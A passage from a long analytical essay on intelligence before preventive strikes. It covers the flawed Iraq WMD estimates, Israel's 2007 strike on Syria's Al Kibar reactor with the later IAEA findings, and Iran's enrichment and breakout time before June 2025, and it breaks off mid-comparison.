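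The dissenting departments disagreed about whether Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still joined the majority in concluding that it was. One of its analysts later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. Only the State Department's bureau dissented from that conclusion. It thought Saddam still wanted a bomb and was making at least a limited effort to get one, but it saw no compelling case that he had a coherent programme and declined to predict when he might succeed.

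### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service reported to the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium. Iraq already held about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA inspected each year. A secret purchase would therefore have mattered mainly because inspectors would not have known about it.

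The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger in February 2002 to look into a reported deal to sell uranium to Iraq. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract, but that he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and assumed it wanted to discuss yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate mentioned the reported deal in its body but not in its key judgements. The State Department called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

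In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome what appeared to be papers from the deal. The State Department soon doubted them, but the CIA did not examine them for months. On 28 January 2003 President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. When the IAEA received copies of the papers, it immediately concluded that they were forgeries. One dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its reports in April, after the invasion.

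The British government said it had other intelligence. Lord Butler's official inquiry, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), accepted this and judged the British claim well founded, mainly because Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999. But the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. It also found that Iraq had apparently turned down an offer of uranium from a Ugandan businessman in 2001.

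### Curveball

The agencies relied almost entirely on one source for biological weapons, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad, code-named Curveball. He said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 of his reports, which it got from a foreign intelligence service that would not let Americans question him. The DIA did not try to check his honesty because it saw its role as only passing the reports on. Largely because of Curveball, the agencies went from estimating that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it had them.

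There were plenty of warnings about Curveball's claims. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took, but analysts speculated that the wall was temporary and meant to deceive. That autumn a representative of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up.

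The division chief said he passed this warning to the CIA's deputy director shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The deputy director told the commission that he remembered no such conversation. Powell had spent days trying to remove weak evidence from his speech, but he used Curveball's story without hearing of the doubts.

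The estimate cited several sources for the mobile laboratories, but the other three had supplied only one report each. One of them retracted his story after the war. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, which went into both the estimate and Powell's speech.

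Curveball claimed he was present at a 1998 accident that killed twelve workers. Travel records later showed he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA first questioned him in March 2004 and then withdrew his reports. Two suspicious trailers that troops found in 2003 were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

### How one guess held up another

The judgement that Iraq had chemical weapons rested mostly on sightings of trucks. In spring 2002, analysts saw a distinctive type of tanker truck in satellite pictures of Iraqi ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, so the analysts took them as a sign of chemical weapons. They saw so many shipments that they concluded Iraq must have issued these weapons to its army, and so must have made more within the past year. The agencies therefore reported that Iraq had resumed production, and that Saddam probably had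 at least 100 tons of chemical agents and possibly 500.

The trucks could also have been carrying water or standing by for fires, and traffic may not have increased at all. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons activity in Iraq during 2001 and 2002. It expanded the coverage in March 2002, just when the analysts began to notice more trucks, and not all the analysts knew about the change.

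Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three steps in such a chain is 80% likely to be right if the one before it is. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If analysts treat each step as settled before starting the next, they will be very confident in a conclusion that is almost as likely to be wrong as right. In *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004), Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, described this as a "layering effect", in which the qualifications drop out and only the judgement is left.

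The same thing happened across the weapons programmes. Some chemical weapons analysts doubted that Iraq had large stocks, but Curveball's reports about biological weapons persuaded them that it was hiding a chemical programme as well. The Energy Department, which had rejected the tubes as evidence, relied partly on the Niger reports, which no other agency gave much weight. The nuclear, chemical and biological findings depended on one another and on a shared belief about what Saddam was like, but they looked independent to someone reading the summary.

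### What the inspectors told the Security Council

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspections resumed on 27 November, which let governments test the estimate before acting on it. By 27 January 2003 the IAEA had carried out 139 inspections at about 106 locations and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, according to Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*.

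According to the UN record, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the council on 7 March that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also reported no sign that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. His inspectors had concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

Hans Blix, who led the UN inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, gave a more mixed report. Iraq had become more cooperative since the end of January, probably because of military pressure, but it still had not accounted for all its old weapons. He said resolving the remaining questions would take months, rather than weeks or years.

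The inspectors did not get those months. On the night of 16 March the US government advised ElBaradei to pull his staff out of Baghdad, he said in remarks published by the UN (2003). Blix presented his plan for the remaining work to the Security Council on 19 March, hours before the invasion began. The Acronym Institute's *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament* (2003) reproduces the text.

The inspections did not stop the war, partly because American officials distrusted them. On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that he thought ElBaradei was wrong, and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam was doing. He was drawing on the experience of 1991, when inspectors discovered a nuclear weapons program that the IAEA had missed. The Bush administration also held that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed, so the inspectors' failure to find weapons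 could not settle the matter. And by March a large invasion force was waiting in the Gulf, and keeping it there through months of further inspections would have been expensive.

An empty search is evidence that there is nothing to find, even though Cheney was right that inspectors can miss things. Suppose an official is 80% sure that a programme exists and thinks each search has a 70% chance of missing it. The official should be about 74% sure after one empty search and about 40% sure after five, if the searches are independent. The searches in Iraq were not fully independent, since a good enough deception could have defeated all of them, so confidence should have fallen more slowly. The American agencies' confidence hardly fell at all. In January 2003, with inspectors back in the country, they repeated their figure of 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons.

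### What the inquiries found

The Iraq Survey Group, led by Charles Duelfer, published its main findings in 2004. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had also destroyed its biological weapons that year and probably got rid of its remaining bulk agent by 1992. But the intelligence agencies had been right that Iraq was building missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed.

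Duelfer also found that Saddam wanted to rebuild the capability to make such weapons once the UN lifted its sanctions, mainly with Iran in mind, though he had no formal written plan. In the meantime, he left some doubt about what he had so that Iran would not think him defenceless. His scientists were gradually leaving, and Iraq's ability to restart a nuclear programme shrank steadily after 1991.

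So the estimate of Iraq's weapons and programmes in 2002 was clearly a false positive. It is less certain what Saddam would have done by 2012. The realistic alternative to invasion in 2003 was to continue the sanctions and inspections that had kept him from rebuilding for twelve years, though defenders of the war can argue that sanctions were eroding and that he would have tried again when they ended.

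In Britain, Butler found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified and left out warnings about how thin the evidence was, though he found no deliberate distortion. The American WMD Commission told Bush that his agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about these weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. The commission thought it reasonable to suspect Saddam, but blamed analysts for turning that suspicion into a presumption, so that they in effect demanded proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons.

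Neither the commission nor the Senate committee found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. But the Carnegie Endowment (2005) argued that the public still could not tell whether the White House had pushed too hard. The White House had also refused to show the Senate committee the president's daily briefings. Analysts may also be influenced without being given orders. The Energy Department official who described his department's reluctance to contradict the case for war said that nobody had pressed the department.

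### Plausible, but too certain

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the inquiries were too quick to infer bad reasoning from a bad result. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), he accepted many of their criticisms but argued that better work would have made the analysts less certain without changing their conclusion. Saddam had built and used these weapons before, lied about them, and obstructed inspectors even though this meant years of sanctions. The simplest explanation was that he had something to hide. Hardly anyone proposed that he had destroyed his weapons and was unwilling to prove it, and the idea would have sounded far-fetched.

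Jervis also pointed out that the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war, such as France and Germany, mostly believed that Iraq had such weapons too. This makes White House pressure an unlikely main cause of the error. In his view, the analysts' real fault was not noticing how much their general view of Saddam shaped their reading of each clue. They then counted the clues as support for that view.

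His defence is more convincing for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear weapons. Whether the tubes fitted an Iraqi rocket was a technical question that analysts could have answered in 2002, and without the tubes little of the nuclear argument remained. His defence is also more convincing for October 2002 than for March 2003, by which time ElBaradei had reported his results.

Jervis doubted that a more cautious estimate would have prevented the war. A government that fears waiting may attack on a 50% chance as readily as on a 90% chance. Cheney's "one percent doctrine" reportedly called for treating even a 1% chance of some threats as a certainty. A more cautious estimate might have mattered more to Congress and allies, whom the administration had to persuade.

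### What the war cost

Estimates of the death toll differ partly because researchers counted different things. Iraq Body Count, a volunteer project based in Britain, counts violent deaths reported in the news or in hospital, morgue and official records. Its total is a minimum because some killings leave no record and it excludes people who died of illness when hospitals or water supplies failed.

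*Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian et al., 2013), a study in PLOS Medicine, used a survey instead. Interviewers visited 2,000 households in 100 randomly chosen places and asked about deaths in the family since 2001. The death rate rose from 2.89 per 1,000 people a year before the invasion to 4.55 afterwards. An extra 1.66 deaths per 1,000 people a year, in a population of nearly 30 million over a little more than eight years, comes to about 400,000 deaths. The study attributed more than 60% of these directly to violence.

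The Costs of War project at Brown University combines existing counts of civilians, soldiers, police and insurgents killed, and includes deaths from the later war against Islamic State.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Recorded violent deaths, about four-fifths of them civilians | 2003 to 2011 | about 162,000 |
| Hagopian and colleagues | Deaths above the pre-war rate, from any cause | March 2003 to mid-2011 | about 405,000 (95% range 48,000 to 751,000) |
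| Costs of War | Deaths from direct violence | March 2003 to March 2023 | 280,000 to 315,000 |

Hagopian and colleagues added about 56,000 deaths for families who had fled the country, bringing their total to about 461,000. Their range is very wide because they extrapolated from a small sample to the whole country. Its low end is hard to believe, since Iraq Body Count had recorded more than three times as many violent deaths. Insurgents and militias killed a large share of the victims, and people disagree about how far the invaders are responsible for those deaths. About 4,500 American troops also died.

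Estimates of the war's financial cost also vary with what they include. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had approved $815 billion for the Iraq war and related operations up to 2014. In *Blood and Treasure* (2023), written for Costs of War, Neta Crawford also counted interest on war borrowing, increases in the ordinary defence budget and medical care for veterans. She put American spending on the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.79 trillion by 2023, or $2.89 trillion including veterans' care up to 2050. Neither estimate covers Iraqi losses. In December 2002 Mitch Daniels, the White House budget director, had told the New York Times that a war with Iraq might cost $50 billion to $60 billion.

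## Al Kibar, 2007: a reactor confirmed, a weapons programme not

In the spring of 2007, Israel showed the Bush administration photographs of a nuclear reactor under construction inside a building in the Syrian desert. Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September. Syria did not retaliate, and nobody has shown that it tried to build another. Al Kibar is therefore the favourite example of people who think preventive attacks can work cleanly.

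### What the photographs showed

The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, given to reporters on 24 April 2008, shows that officials investigated for years before they knew what they had found. In 2001 they began to receive information pointing to dealings between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians, which analysts later traced back to about 1997. In 2005 the investigation turned to the province of Deir ez-Zor, where satellite pictures showed a large, plain building near the Euphrates that already looked complete. Analysts could not tell what it was for because it had no obvious cooling system, heavy ventilation or electrical supply.

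The photographs from inside settled that. American officials would say only that they had "acquired" them. The usual story is that Mossad agents copied them from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna. A Slovak blog post by Nanias, *Sýrsky (vojenský) jadrový reaktor*, dates this to March 2006. David Makovsky's New Yorker article *The Silent Strike* (2012), which draws on his interviews with Israeli and American officials, dates it to March 2007. That fits better with the American statement that the decisive information came that spring.

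Analysts first had to check that the pictures came from the building they had seen from above. They matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls, and traced a ventilation duct from inside one room to the window where it emerged in the satellite image.

The pictures showed a gas-graphite reactor, the type that Iraq had tried to buy from France in the 1970s. Graphite slows the neutrons, and carbon dioxide carries away the heat. Such a reactor runs on natural uranium, so its owner needs no enrichment plant. The pictures also showed a steel-lined concrete vessel with a grid of vertical tubes in its top for fuel and control rods. The grid resembled the one in the Yongbyon reactor, which produced North Korea's plutonium. No other country had built this type of reactor for 35 years. The building had also resembled Yongbyon from the outside until the Syrians added thin outer walls and a false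 roof.

A reporter objected that the design went back to Calder Hall, an old British reactor whose technology had been available for decades, so Syria might have copied it without help. In addition to the design, the officials relied on a photograph, taken in Syria, of the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant beside the head of the Syrian Atomic Energy Commission.

### High confidence in the reactor, low confidence in the bomb

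The officials had given President Bush four conclusions, with different levels of confidence:

| Conclusion | Confidence when Israel struck |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear work | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, rising after the strike |
| The reactor was meant to supply a nuclear weapons programme | Low |

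They believed all four. They reached the last by elimination: the reactor had no power lines, it was poorly suited to research, and Syria would hardly have taken on the expense and political risk of a secret plutonium reactor for anything but a bomb. But they had not found the other parts of a weapons programme. They saw no reprocessing plant in the area, reported no work on a weapon design, and could not tell reporters where the uranium fuel would come from. When a reporter said the project made no sense without reprocessing, one official agreed.

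"Low confidence" therefore meant that the analysts had little direct evidence, not that they thought the conclusion unlikely. This was more careful than the American work on Iraq in 2002, and one official said they were applying lessons about rigour from earlier experience. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, was much less careful. It claimed "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, but did not say how strong that reason was.

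The missing parts also affect how urgent the danger was. The officials thought the reactor was similar in size to Yongbyon, which produces about 25 megawatts of heat. Such a reactor typically makes slightly less than a gram of plutonium per megawatt per day. If Al Kibar had run for 300 days, it would have made 25 × 300 × 0.9 grams, or nearly 7 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. But Syria had no known means of extracting this plutonium from the radioactive fuel. The reactor could have started within weeks or months, while a bomb was probably years away.

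### Bush declines, Olmert strikes

In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush writes that Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked him to bomb the building. Bush replied that he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. He preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, keeping force in reserve. The official who spoke for the administration in April 2008 likewise described a mix of diplomacy and military threats that would have stopped the reactor from ever running.

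Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to strike the reactor. In *In My Time* (2011), he recalls that Bush asked a meeting of advisers whether anyone agreed with Cheney, and no one raised a hand. He blames their caution partly on the bad intelligence about Iraq's weapons.

Olmert told Bush that he found the diplomatic plan disturbing. According to the American briefing, Israel considered a Syrian nuclear capability a threat to its existence. Israel neither asked for nor received a "green light".

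The two leaders seem to have largely agreed on the facts, but they disagreed about whether a reactor was enough to justify an attack. Bush would have had to defend an American attack to Congress and to allies who remembered Iraq in 2003, and his own agencies could not have confirmed a weapons programme. For Olmert, the reactor was the part of the programme he could most easily destroy, and time was running out. After Syria finished the pipeline and pump house in early August, satellites would have given no further warning before start-up. Bombing the reactor after that could have spread radioactivity beside the Euphrates.

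Israel therefore had a deadline for bombing the reactor safely, but it could have waited longer without facing a Syrian nuclear weapon. The reactor would then have been a much more dangerous target. It is harder to judge whether Bush's plan would have worked. Syria obstructed inspectors for years after the raid, which suggests that it would have stalled, but it might have bargained differently while it still had a reactor to save.

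### A raid that nobody admitted

Israel sent F-15s, supported by aircraft that jammed Syrian radar. Shoham, writing for the BESA Center, counts four strike aircraft and thinks casualties were probably very low, while Nanias says eight aircraft took part. The bombs wrecked the reactor hall before the Syrians had loaded any fuel.

Begin had announced the Osirak raid within a day, but Olmert said nothing publicly about the strike on Al Kibar. Bush writes that he considered revealing the operation, but Olmert wanted complete secrecy so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would not feel forced to retaliate. Washington told only 22 members of Congress that autumn. The administration official gave the same reason in April 2008, saying that Assad would have come under great pressure to retaliate if other governments had confirmed what Syria had lost.

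Assad also had his own reasons to keep quiet. Admitting the loss of a reactor would have revealed that he had hidden it from the IAEA. He told the BBC that Israel had hit an empty, unfinished military building, according to Al-Bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026). Claiming that Israel had destroyed nothing of value also gave him less reason to retaliate.

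This is a good but incomplete explanation of Syria's restraint. Syria was far weaker than Israel and had reason to avoid a war anyway. It also stayed quiet after the Americans published their evidence, seven months after the raid. Foreign governments' protests were muted as well. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018, when ministers presented it as a warning to Iran.

The secrecy made the evidence easier to destroy. Syrian crews worked at night and under tarpaulins, and on 10 October they blew up what remained of the building. By the end of the month they had buried the site, and they later put up another building on top of it. Outside experts had little evidence in the meantime. In October 2007 the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis reserved judgement on reports of a reactor. *The Box on the Euphrates*, a collection of Arms Control Wonk posts, shows that he announced the first real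 evidence only on the day of the American briefing.

### What the inspectors found, before and after Assad

Syria let IAEA inspectors visit in June 2008 but refused to let them return (Taipei Times, 2010). In 2011 the agency judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Its board found that Syria had breached its safeguards obligations and referred the country to the Security Council. Syria was by then sliding into civil war, and little changed for more than a decade.

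In 2024, inspectors took samples at three places connected with Al Kibar and found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them. Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making reactor fuel, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and in June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised the agency unrestricted access.

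The largest discovery came the next year, when Syria told the agency in a letter of 17 July 2026 about a site it had never declared. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that inspectors had to break down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material (Los Angeles Times, *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons*, 2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026) adds that 55 tonnes were already in fuel rods and that Syria had made the fuel itself. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes of fuel, so this fuel was probably a first load for the Syrian reactor.

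Excavation at Al Kibar also exposed cooling equipment of the kind a reactor needs. Press accounts of the agency's confidential report differ slightly. Murphy wrote that it confirmed a reactor, while Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* says it found only that a reactor was "very likely". Given the fuel, the cooling system and the photographs, it is hard to think of anything else the building could have been.

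The new findings provide less evidence of a bomb than of a reactor. The agency identified a site that had stored construction materials and was meant for "planned reprocessing activities", a phrase quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). This supports the guess that American officials made in 2007, since the absence of reprocessing had puzzled them most. But Népszava's *Hetvenhárom tonna urán került elő Szíriában, lezárták az Aszad-korszak atomügyét* reports that the IAEA did not establish that there was a working reprocessing plant or a finished explosive device.

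Grossi had earlier told the Associated Press that some of Syria's activities were probably related to nuclear weapons. In September 2026 he called the reactor very efficient at making bomb material but said that intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). The board closed the case two days later without objection. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that follows proliferation, complained that the report left out the full scope of the reprocessing project and of North Korea's role (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). Grossi said that nobody had asked him to pursue the North Korean connection. No UN panel is left to pursue it either (Pescali, 2026, *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*).

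### How clean a success?

Israel was right that its target was a reactor, which sets Al Kibar apart from Iraq in 2003. Defenders of the strike also point out that Islamic State, the jihadist group, seized most of Deir ez-Zor province in 2014 and held the area around the site until 2017. If the reactor had started in late 2007 and run steadily until then, its fuel would have contained about 40 kg of plutonium.

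The prospect of Islamic State holding the reactor is alarming, but it depends on a war that nobody foresaw in 2007 and on Assad leaving his most valuable installation to the rebels. Islamic State would have struggled to extract plutonium from the fuel, so radioactive contamination would have been the more realistic danger. A nuclear-armed Assad in a civil war might have been worse. Both scenarios support the result of the strike more than Olmert's decision to order it, because he could not have known that the war was coming.

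The lack of any known attempt to rebuild is stronger evidence. Saddam put his own scientists to work on a larger secret programme within months of the Osirak strike. Assad, however, had bought much of his programme from North Korea, which American officials believed was motivated by money, and he could not easily replace the reactor without his supplier. He also had a shrinking economy and, from 2011, a war for survival. These troubles make it difficult to isolate the effect of the bombing. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *시리아, 북한 도움으로 만든 핵물질 ‘더티밤 원료’ 내준다* reports one suspicious sign, that North Korea may have tried to sell Syria graphite rods in 2012. This proves little, because graphite also has uses outside reactors.

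Shoham's verdict that the raid "fully halted" the programme is still an overstatement. Israel destroyed the reactor, but Syria kept enough fuel to load another and hid it for almost nineteen years. Syria may have kept the fuel as a hedge, or it may have had no way to get rid of it without confessing. After Assad fell, Israeli aircraft bombed the entrances of a storage complex known as Site 99 to keep people out, and Israeli officials threatened to strike again if the material stored there was not removed. In July 2026 the United States brokered a deal over the site instead.

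Other attackers may well find a vulnerable reactor that has not yet started up, since every reactor passes through that stage. They are much less likely to find a state that depends so heavily on one foreign supplier, or to get photographs from inside the building. Secrecy is even harder to repeat. Israel could keep quiet about one raid on one isolated building, and Assad could pretend the raid had hit nothing, but neither side can do that when a bombing campaign lasts for days and the target state has already declared the sites to inspectors.

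## Iran before June 2025: how close it was to a bomb, and who judged it so

By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and could probably have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within a couple of weeks. American and Israeli intelligence agencies both believed that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered a bomb to be built. Iran's progress was much less secret than Iraq's or Syria's had been, because IAEA inspectors regularly measured the uranium. The United States and Israel disagreed mainly about how long they could safely leave Iran that close to a bomb.

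### The weapons programme stops in 2003

In August 2002 an opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran was also running a secret weapons programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), American officials and the IAEA concluded that the programme aimed to arm the Shahab-3 missile with an implosion bomb, in which explosives crush a core of fissile material.

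In 2005 the US intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons". They changed their assessment after receiving new intelligence in the first half of 2007, and that November they judged, again with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003. Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013) describes how the failure over Iraq had changed their methods. They checked whether Iran had planted the new information, asked the collecting agencies to assess their own sources, and wrote an annex of alternative explanations. Senior intelligence officials were still repeating the 2007 finding in 2012.

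President Bush called the finding "eye-popping", and it reassured people more than it should have. A footnote limited the term "nuclear weapons program" to weapons design and secret uranium work, which left out Iran's declared enrichment. The agencies still thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb sometime between 2010 and 2015. Treverton faults them for not explaining that the supply of this uranium, rather than the design of the bomb, would determine how soon Iran could build one.

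The agencies thought Iran had stopped its weapons programme mainly because of international pressure after the exposure of its sites. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, pointed instead to the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq. If he was right, the invasion helped to stop Iran's weapons programme, although the weapons it was meant to remove from Iraq did not exist. But the two pressures came within months of each other, and outsiders have no good way to separate their effects. The agencies also warned that any Iranian decision to give up the bomb was "inherently reversible".

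### Sabotage, an agreement and its collapse

Iran kept enriching uranium, and its enemies tried to slow it down without an open attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds and probably wrecked about 1,000 of them. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Assassins also killed several nuclear scientists. One was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons work before 2003 and was killed in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel for his death. In April 2021, Iran also blamed Israel for an explosion at Natanz, and days after the explosion it began enriching uranium to 60%.

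The most effective limits came from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran and six world powers concluded in July 2015. Under the terms listed in the Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*, until 2031 Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and stockpile no more than 202 kg of it. Until 2026 it could use only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type to enrich uranium at Natanz. These limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

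President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018, although inspectors were still verifying Iran's compliance. Exactly a year later Iran began to drop its commitments one by one, and by February 2021 it had dropped them all, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras the agency had installed under the agreement. Inspectors could still measure uranium at the declared plants, but they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, so they could not rule out that it had diverted some to a secret plant.

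By 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at three declared sites. In December 2024 it began feeding uranium enriched to 20% into the centrifuges that made 60% material at Fordow, a plant deep inside a mountain. Production there rose to more than 34 kg a month.

### Why 60% is almost 90%

Most of the work of enriching uranium is done before it is of much use in a bomb, and going from 60% uranium-235 to 90% is only a tiny part of it. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. To reach 5%, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other 993 atoms. To reach 60% it has to remove all but 5 of them, and to reach 90% all but 1.

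Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). They first assign each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on *x*, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets closer to being purely one or the other. The work in an enrichment step is the total value of what comes out, including the leftovers, minus the value of what went in:

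SWU = *P* × *V*(product) + *W* × *V*(leftovers) − *F* × *V*(feed)

*P*, *W* and *F* are the masses in kilograms. *V* is 4.869 for natural uranium, 5.771 for leftovers at 0.3%, 0.081 for uranium enriched to 60% and 1.758 for uranium enriched to 90%. The example below is for making 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, the Arms Control Association's figure for one bomb.

| Step | Feed | Product | Leftovers | Work |
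|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to 60% | 6,101 kg at 0.711% | 42 kg at 60% | 6,059 kg at 0.3% | about 5,300 SWU |
| 60% to 90% | 42 kg at 60% | 25 kg at 90% | 17 kg at about 16% | about 60 SWU |

The leftovers of the last step have a value of 1.137 per kilogram, so the work is (25 × 1.758) + (17 × 1.137) − (42 × 0.081), or about 60 SWU. Enriching uranium to 60% therefore takes 5,300 of the 5,360 SWU needed, or about 99%. This assumes that Iran would set aside the 17 kg of leftovers, as a government in a hurry surely would, instead of extracting their remaining uranium-235.

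Iran's production figures give an idea of how long the last step would take. According to the IAEA, two linked groups of up to 350 advanced centrifuges made all of Fordow's 60% uranium. Between 8 February and 16 May 2025, they turned about 380 kg of uranium at 20% into about 113 kg at 60%. By the formula above, that took roughly 550 SWU in 98 days, or between 5 and 6 a day. At that rate, they could do the last 60 SWU in about 11 days, if engineers could adapt the piping without losing time. Experts have estimated ten days, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*. Iran could have gone faster by using more of its centrifuges.

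The same 42 kg gives a rough conversion from stockpile to bombs:

| Date in 2025 | Uranium at up to 60% | Divided by 42 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | 274.8 kg | 6.5 |
| 17 May | 408.6 kg | 9.7 |
| 13 June | 440.9 kg | 10.5 |

These are amounts of material, and Iran had no bombs. The 42 kg is a rule of thumb, and a skilled designer could probably build a bomb with less. Iran could also have made a crude bomb from the 60% uranium without enriching it further.

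### What breakout time leaves out

To turn the enriched gas into a bomb, Iran would have had to convert it to metal, machine the metal into shape, surround it with explosives that fire almost simultaneously, and add a source of neutrons to start the chain reaction. To put the bomb on a missile, it would also have had to make the device small and sturdy enough for a warhead. In May 2025 IAEA inspectors found equipment for making uranium metal installed and ready at Isfahan, but Iran had not put any nuclear material into it.

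Estimates of how long this would take varied with the kind of weapon. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months to produce an actual nuclear weapon", as the Congressional Research Service reports. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington institute, estimated in *Steps to Weaponization* that a crude device would take perhaps six months. The Iran Primer estimates that a warhead mounted on a missile would take from several months to more than a year.

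In 2007 Iran was held back by a lack of enriched uranium, and anyone who wanted to know how close it was to a bomb could count its centrifuges. By 2025 it could make the material for a bomb in days, and the slow part was weapons work that a few scientists could do with computers and a small explosives laboratory. IAEA inspectors were poorly placed to see such work, so governments had to rely on their spies and on judgements about what Khamenei would decide.

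### The sentence that disappeared

Around March 2024 American and Israeli intelligence agencies detected Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives research that could help them build a bomb. American officials did not regard this as a revived weapons programme, but in July 2024 they dropped their regular public statement that Iran was not undertaking "the key nuclear weapons-development activities" needed for a testable device. According to a December 2024 VOA report, they instead said that Iran's activities "better position it to produce one, if it so chooses".

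In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began exploring ways to build a crude device, presumably because it would be quicker. The case of Iraq's aluminium tubes is a reason for some caution about these reports. The agencies noted in 2007 that some Iranian research with commercial or ordinary military uses would also be of limited use for nuclear weapons.

In their March 2025 threat assessment, the American intelligence agencies wrote, "We continue to assess Iran is not building a nuclear weapon." They added that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003, though pressure on him to do so had probably grown (quoted in Tollast, 2025, *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb*). The statement that Iran was not building a weapon was less reassuring than the sentence the agencies had dropped, since a country can reduce the time it would need to build a bomb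 without starting to build one.

### Two readings of the same facts

| | US intelligence | Israeli government |
|---|---|---|
| Had Khamenei ordered a bomb? | No | Its intelligence agencies also thought not |
| What did the new research mean? | Iran was filling gaps in its knowledge, in case it later chose to build | Iran was moving towards a weapon, which was a key reason to attack |
| How long would a bomb take? | Several months, in Milley's 2023 estimate | "It could be a year. It could be within a few months," Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said |

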